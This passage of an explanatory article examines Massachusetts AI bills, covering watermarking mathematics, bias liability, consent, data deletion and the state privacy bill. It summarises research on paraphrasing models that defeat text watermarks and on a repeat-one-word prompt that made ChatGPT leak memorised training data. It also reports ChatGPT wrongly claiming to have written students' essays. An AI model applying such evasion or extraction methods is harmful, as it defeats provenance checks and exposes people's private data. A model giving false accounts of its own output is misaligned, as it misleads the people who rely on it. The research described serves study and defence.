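That objection is strongest against laws like S.31. If every state had its own registry with a threshold of one billion parameters, the Worcester company might have to file fifty forms to run one free model. The objection is weaker against chapter 93M, which covers only very large companies and shares most of its definitions with California's law. One evaluation could also serve several states, since the required tests aren't specific to Massachusetts. Chapter 93M would also let companies meet its incident-reporting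 rules by following equivalent federal ones, if the attorney general approved them.

A harder problem may be finding enough qualified evaluators. The Senate bill would require the attorney general to fund "nascent organizations seeking to become third party evaluators", which suggests that its supporters don't think there are enough yet. Even so, the first evaluations could be due in 2027.

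## The Senate bill: watermarks, bias and consent for data

S.31 set five operating standards for companies besides risk assessments. One dealt with watermarks, one with discrimination, and three with people's data. Each was a single clause, so a company would have had to work out most of the details itself.

### How a text watermark works

The Massachusetts Legislature's text of S.31 allows companies to either program the model "to generate all text with a distinctive watermark" or offer an authentication process that lets a user check whether the model produced a particular output. The watermark option covers only text, so a company with a billion-parameter image generator would have to register but wouldn't have to watermark its pictures.

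Watermarking text was a new idea in January 2023. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, had described a prototype in November 2022. John Kirchenbauer, Jonas Geiping and colleagues published the best-known method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), four days after Finegold filed his bill.

A language model writes one token at a time. It scores every token in its vocabulary and picks among those that score well. Just before each pick, software using Kirchenbauer's method combines the previous token with a secret key to get a random-looking number, and uses that number to put part of the vocabulary on a favored list. It then raises the favored tokens' scores slightly. If "lovely" is on the list and "pleasant" isn't, the model becomes more likely to pick "lovely". The next token gets a new list, so a reader sees nothing odd.

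A detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the list for each position, counts how many tokens came from the favored lists, and compares that count with chance:

z = (g − pT) / √(Tp(1 − p))

Here T is the number of tokens, g is the number from the favored lists, and p is the share expected by chance. The top of the fraction is the surplus of favored tokens, and the bottom is the standard deviation, roughly how far the count would normally vary by chance.

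If half the vocabulary is favored each time (p = 0.5), a 200-token passage would contain an average of 100 favored tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. A count of 140 gives a z of 5.7, and a count that high would occur by chance in roughly one in 100 million passages. In a 20-token passage, 14 favored tokens is the same 70 percent share, but z is only 1.8. A count that high would occur by chance in about one in 17 passages, which is too often to justify accusing a student.

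At a steady 70 percent, z is 0.4 × √T, so a passage needs about 100 tokens to reach a score of 4. About one unmarked text in 30,000 would reach that score by chance, so a university system that checked 100,000 honest essays could expect about three false alarms. S.31 doesn't set a threshold, a minimum length or an acceptable error rate.

The method also works only when the model has several good choices for the next token. When a model recites the Pledge of Allegiance or writes a standard line of code, there is only one good choice, so a small push toward the favored list changes nothing.

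### Paraphrasing and downloadable models

A student can weaken a watermark by rewording the text, because the new words are on the favored lists only by chance. If rewording cuts the favored share from 70 to 55 percent, the 200-token passage scores 1.4 instead of 5.7. The detector would then need about 1,600 tokens to reach a score of 4.

Software can reword text to evade a watermark. In *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models* (2025), Abdulrahman Diaa, Toluwani Aremu and Nils Lukas trained paraphrasing models to defeat watermarks. The models evaded every watermark tested, including ones they hadn't been trained against, and took little computing power to train. A watermark can still reveal when someone pastes in an answer unchanged, as most hurried students probably do.

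Watermarking is harder to ensure with models that anyone can download. The ten-person company in Worcester from the registration example could switch on a watermark, since free software for running models includes the option. But the software adds the mark while the model generates tokens, so anyone who runs the same model at home can leave it off.

A developer could try to train the watermark into the model instead. Thibaud Gloaguen, Nikola Jovanović and colleagues tested such methods in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) and found that the watermarks did not survive common changes to a model, such as further training or merging it with another model. S.31 would have required the Worcester company to mark its text, but a student with a good laptop could still have produced unmarked text.

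### The authentication option and plagiarism

OpenAI could have skipped watermarks and chosen the authentication process. As worded, the clause has the model offer this process, so a company might argue that users can ask the chatbot whether it wrote something, but that doesn't work. In 2023 an instructor at Texas A&M University-Commerce asked ChatGPT whether it had written students' essays, and it wrongly answered yes for at least some of them.

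A better process would store everything the model writes and let people search it. Kalpesh Krishna, Yixiao Song and colleagues tried this in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023). With a database of 15 million outputs, they detected 80 to 97 percent of paraphrased texts while wrongly flagging 1 percent of human-written ones.

The drawback is that the company would have to store people's conversations for years, and another clause of S.31 requires it to delete data it no longer needs. The bill also makes the check available to "a user", which may not include a teacher without an account.

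The stated purpose of the watermark in S.31 is to prevent plagiarism, but a watermark only identifies text that came from a particular model. It would help a teacher whose student handed in ChatGPT's work, which was one of Finegold's worries. It would not show that ChatGPT had copied a paragraph from a newspaper, because the detector doesn't compare the text with any source. Nor would it catch a student who copied an encyclopedia by hand. To find copying, a school needs software that searches for matching passages.

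### Labels in later laws

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, has almost the opposite coverage, applying to images, video and audio but not text. It covers providers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users, so the Worcester company would be exempt. Those providers must put a hidden disclosure in what their systems create, offer users a visible label, and run a free public detection tool. California therefore requires both marking and checking for the media it covers, whereas S.31 would have let a company choose between them.

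Governor Newsom signed SB 942 in 2024, and a 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved its start date from January to August 2026. The amendment also added duties that take effect later for large online platforms, which must show users the origin information that files carry, and for makers of cameras and other recording devices. S.31 did not address what platforms do with hidden marks, which do little good if the websites where people see a picture ignore them or strip them out.

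In Congress, the AI Labeling Act, from Senators Brian Schatz and John Kennedy, would require clear disclosures on AI-generated content and chatbots. The COPIED Act, from Senator Maria Cantwell and colleagues, would have a federal agency develop standards for watermarks and origin information, and would forbid people to remove that information to deceive. Developing standards first seems wiser than S.31's approach, because the word "distinctive" gives engineers very little guidance. The European Union's AI Act includes text in its marking rule, so lawmakers had an alternative to California's choice to leave text out.

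### Who answers for a biased result

Under S.31's first standard, the model "shall not be used to engage in discrimination or bias" based on characteristics that state or federal law protects. The standard doesn't specify whose use it covers, but the duty falls on the company operating the model, so the company would be responsible if its users used the model to discriminate.

Massachusetts law already forbids landlords to reject tenants for receiving housing assistance, so a landlord who asked ChatGPT to screen out rental applicants with housing vouchers would be liable even without S.31. The bill would also let the attorney general sue OpenAI.

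The clause has no exception for a company that took sensible precautions. A company can install filters and close accounts, but it can't guarantee that no user will get around them. Chapter 93A would soften the rule somewhat, because it requires knowledge for civil penalties. Governing summarized the rule as a duty to "prevent" discriminatory use, which is more reasonable than the bill's wording.

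Other cases are less obvious than the landlord's. An employer with no wish to discriminate might ask a model to rank résumés, and the model might still favor some groups. A single ranking wouldn't reveal this, so a tester would have to submit many pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the results. If the model recommended 30 percent of one group and 20 percent of another, the second group's rate would be two-thirds of the first's, below the four-fifths ratio that federal hiring guidelines use as a warning sign. S.31 requires regular risk assessments but doesn't mention a test like this. It also doesn't define "bias", which could cover anything from a skewed ranking to an offensive joke.

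Colorado's AI Act of 2024, SB 24-205, divided responsibility between the developers of "high-risk" systems and the businesses using them, which the act calls deployers. Developers had to take reasonable care against foreseeable discrimination and give deployers the information they needed to assess the system. Deployers also had a duty of care, and had to assess the system's impact, tell people when AI was helping to decide something important about them, such as a job or a loan, and offer an appeal if the decision went against them.

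Under Colorado's 2024 act, the Springfield landlord would have been a deployer, and OpenAI would not automatically have been responsible for the landlord's choice. That is fairer than S.31 but requires much more paperwork. Colorado's lawmakers postponed the act from February to 30 June 2026 to give themselves time to rewrite it, so the 2024 text is more useful for comparison with S.31 than as a guide to a Colorado company's current duties.

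The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act establishing the Massachusetts data privacy act* (2025), or S.2619, takes part of the same approach. It is the Senate's version of a general privacy bill. If a company profiled someone to help make a decision about housing, work, credit or similar matters, that person could question the result, learn the reason for it, and find out what might have changed it. If the decision relied on wrong data, the person could have the data corrected and the decision reconsidered. S.31 gave the rejected tenant none of these rights.

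### Security for training data

Companies under S.31 would also need "reasonable security measures to protect the data of individuals used to train the model". Securing the training files would not be enough, because the model itself can leak data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues told ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. It eventually stopped repeating the word and produced passages from its training data, some with real people's contact details. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 memorized passages for about $200. Reasonable security would therefore have to include testing what training data a model reveals.

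But the clause has an odd gap. In March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed payment details for a small share of subscribers. S.31's security rule would not have covered the payment details because they aren't used to train the model, though other Massachusetts rules on personal information might have.

### Consent from everyone on the web

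The consent clause is the most demanding in the bill. It requires a company to "obtain informed consent from individuals before collecting, using or disclosing their data". Those individuals may never have used the model, and the clause has no exception for public information. Governing listed it as a rule about consent from "users". If Finegold meant that, companies could have complied fairly easily with a clear request at sign-up.

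A local newspaper's web page about a high school hockey game might name the coach and six players, quote a parent, and include comments from readers. A company would seem to need consent from all of them to train a model on the page. If its collection of pages named a million people, and finding and asking each one took only a minute, the work would take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years for one full-time employee. Many people would be impossible to find, and some would refuse. Large models learn from billions of pages, so on this reading nobody could lawfully train one on the open web.

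The consent requirement also causes problems after training. If a user asks a chatbot to polish an email about a sister's diagnosis, the company collects the sister's data without asking her. If someone asks who the governor of Massachusetts is, the answer arguably discloses Maura Healey's data. A court would surely look for a narrower reading, and the attorney general could have written one into the regulations. "Their data" might mean only data that people gave the company themselves. That reading would make the law workable, but it would remove the protection for people whose words and personal details were scraped from websites.

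There is a reasonable case for protecting those people. Someone who posted on a forum in 2009 did not expect a company to train a commercial product on the post, and can't easily withdraw it now. Senator Michael Moore said in 2025, according to his office, that people whose data trains AI models have even less legal protection than people who use the models. But a consent rule without exceptions also lets politicians and company executives block the use of news stories about them, which is hard to defend.

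California's AB 2013 requires disclosure instead of consent. Since January 2026, developers of generative AI available to Californians have had to post a summary of their training data. It must cover where the data came from and whether it includes personal information, copyrighted works or purchased material. The summary somewhat resembles the training data description in S.31's registration, but it is public. A forum user could learn that a company trained on personal information, but AB 2013 gives that user no way to object.

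Some members of Congress want to require consent for the use of training data. The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, a 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would let people sue companies that train AI on their personal data or copyrighted works without express permission. The COPIED Act would require consent to train AI on works that carry protected origin information. This narrower rule would be easier for an engineer to follow, because they could tell from the file itself that they needed permission.

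### Deleting data that a model has learned

S.31 would also require companies to delete or de-identify data "collected from individuals" once it is no longer needed for the model's intended purpose. This may not cover the hockey story, because the company collected it from a newspaper. For data the rule does cover, the company largely decides how long to keep it. If it plans to train a new version every year, it can always argue that it still needs the old data.

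De-identifying data takes more than removing names. In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, identified Massachusetts governor William Weld's medical records in a supposedly anonymous state data set by matching birth date, sex and ZIP code with voter rolls. S.31 doesn't define de-identification, but S.2619 does, and requires that nobody could reasonably link the data to a person or a device.

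Deleting a file also doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. The surest way to do that is to retrain the model without the file, which can cost millions of dollars. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete models it had built with users' pictures. S.31 refers only to data, though, so a company could probably have kept the model.

### The Massachusetts privacy bill

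Massachusetts residents are most likely to get some of these protections from a data privacy bill, S.2619, rather than an AI bill. The Senate passed it by 40 to 0 in September 2025. The House passed its own version by 146 to 0 on 4 June 2026, according to WBUR's *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill* (2026). Representative Tricia Farley-Bouvier, who co-chairs the technology committee, told reporters that lawmakers "have to do data privacy first" because later technology bills depend on it.

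Both versions exclude publicly available information from "personal data", so a company could train on the hockey story without asking anyone. The House text that went to the floor, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act establishing the Massachusetts consumer data privacy act* (2026), has more exceptions to this exclusion than the Senate's. One exception matters especially for AI: if a company combines several public sources to infer something sensitive about a person, such as a religion or an illness, the inference doesn't count as public. A chatbot that inferred someone's sexual orientation by combining old posts could get its operator in trouble.

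The two versions also define consent, which S.31 did not. To consent, a person must take a clear, specific and informed step, and accepting general terms of use isn't enough. Farley-Bouvier told WBUR that this could be a button, though "a lot clearer than what we experience now". The House bill requires this consent before companies sell or share sensitive data, but not before every use of data.

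For ordinary data, both bills rely more on limiting collection than on requiring consent. Under the Senate bill, according to state senator Will Brownsberger's summary, companies could collect only what they reasonably need to provide their product or service. GovTech's *Massachusetts House Approves Data Privacy Protections* (2026) describes a similar limit in the House bill. Companies will probably argue about whether improving a future model counts as providing the current service. The Senate bill also lets people demand deletion of their data, even data the company got from someone else, whereas S.31 would have let the company decide when it was finished with the data. Under the Senate bill, the company has 45 days to respond to a deletion request, with one possible extension of 20 days.

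The Senate version's main threshold for coverage is 60,000 consumers and the House version's is 100,000, but the House version also covers businesses that handle any sensitive data outside payments. If one customer told the Worcester company's chatbot about an illness, the company might be covered only by the House version.

They also disagree about lawsuits. The House would let individuals sue "large data holders", which it defines as companies with data on more than two million consumers or sensitive data on more than 200,000. Only the attorney general could sue smaller ones. In *Lawmakers should finish what they started*, the ACLU of Massachusetts argues for a private right to sue and points out that chapter 93A already has one. S.31 used only the part of chapter 93A that lets the attorney general sue.

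Six negotiators have been working on a compromise since June. The Massachusetts Legislature's history of the bill lists Finegold among them, along with Farley-Bouvier and House majority leader Michael Moran. Action Network's *What's Left in the Legislative Session?* (2026) counted data privacy among twelve bills still in conference in November, and the bill does not appear to have come out by early December. Moran doesn't expect lawmakers to finish all the outstanding bills, according to Lisinski (2026), in *Lower your expectations*. Any that don't reach the governor before the term ends on 5 January 2027 will expire. (If both the privacy bill and the Senate's frontier AI rules pass, someone will have to renumber one of them, since each would create a chapter 93M.)

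### What the committee kept

In December 2023 the technology committee voted unanimously for S.2539, a redraft of S.31, according to Senator Michael Moore's *Landmark Cybersecurity and AI Bill Approved by Legislative Committee* (2023). The redraft dropped the company registry, the billion-parameter threshold and the watermark rule, but kept the data rules on security, consent and deletion almost word for word.

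S.2539 no longer places these duties directly on companies. It creates a 21-member Automated Decision Making Control Board, drawn from government, universities, business and civil rights groups, and requires the board to regulate training data. The board's rules would cover security measures, informed consent "as defined by the board", and deletion or de-identification. Letting the board define consent could solve S.31's biggest problem, because the board could require consent for using a private message but not a newspaper story.

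The redraft covers far more organizations than S.31 did. It applies to government bodies and to any entity in Massachusetts that uses an "automated decision system", meaning any program meant to aid or replace human decisions. A small shop that uses scheduling software might be covered, but a chatbot that only writes poems might not count as such a system. Each violation could cost up to $1,000, and each day would count as a separate violation.

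The rule against bias also changed. The board would promote fairness in all covered systems, but the detailed duties would fall on government bodies, which would need procedures to check whether a system harms some groups more than others and to address the harm. Instead of S.31's registry of AI companies, the board would publish a list of the automated decision systems that government uses. This would be more directly useful to residents, who could learn, for example, whether software helps decide their benefits.

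S.2539 did not become law, and Moore filed it again in January 2025 as S.49, with Senator James Eldridge joining in March. The Massachusetts Legislature's text of S.49 keeps the board and all three data clauses unchanged. It also repeats S.2539's lettering mistake, placing subsection (g) before a second subsection (f). That section omits the registry, the parameter threshold and the watermark rule. The bill's official description mentions only cybersecurity training for public employees.

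The committee approved S.49 on 12 May 2025 and sent it to Senate Ways and Means. The Legislature's bill history showed no further action as of March 2026. Unless the bill passes before 5 January, the clauses that ChatGPT helped Finegold's staff write will expire for a second time.
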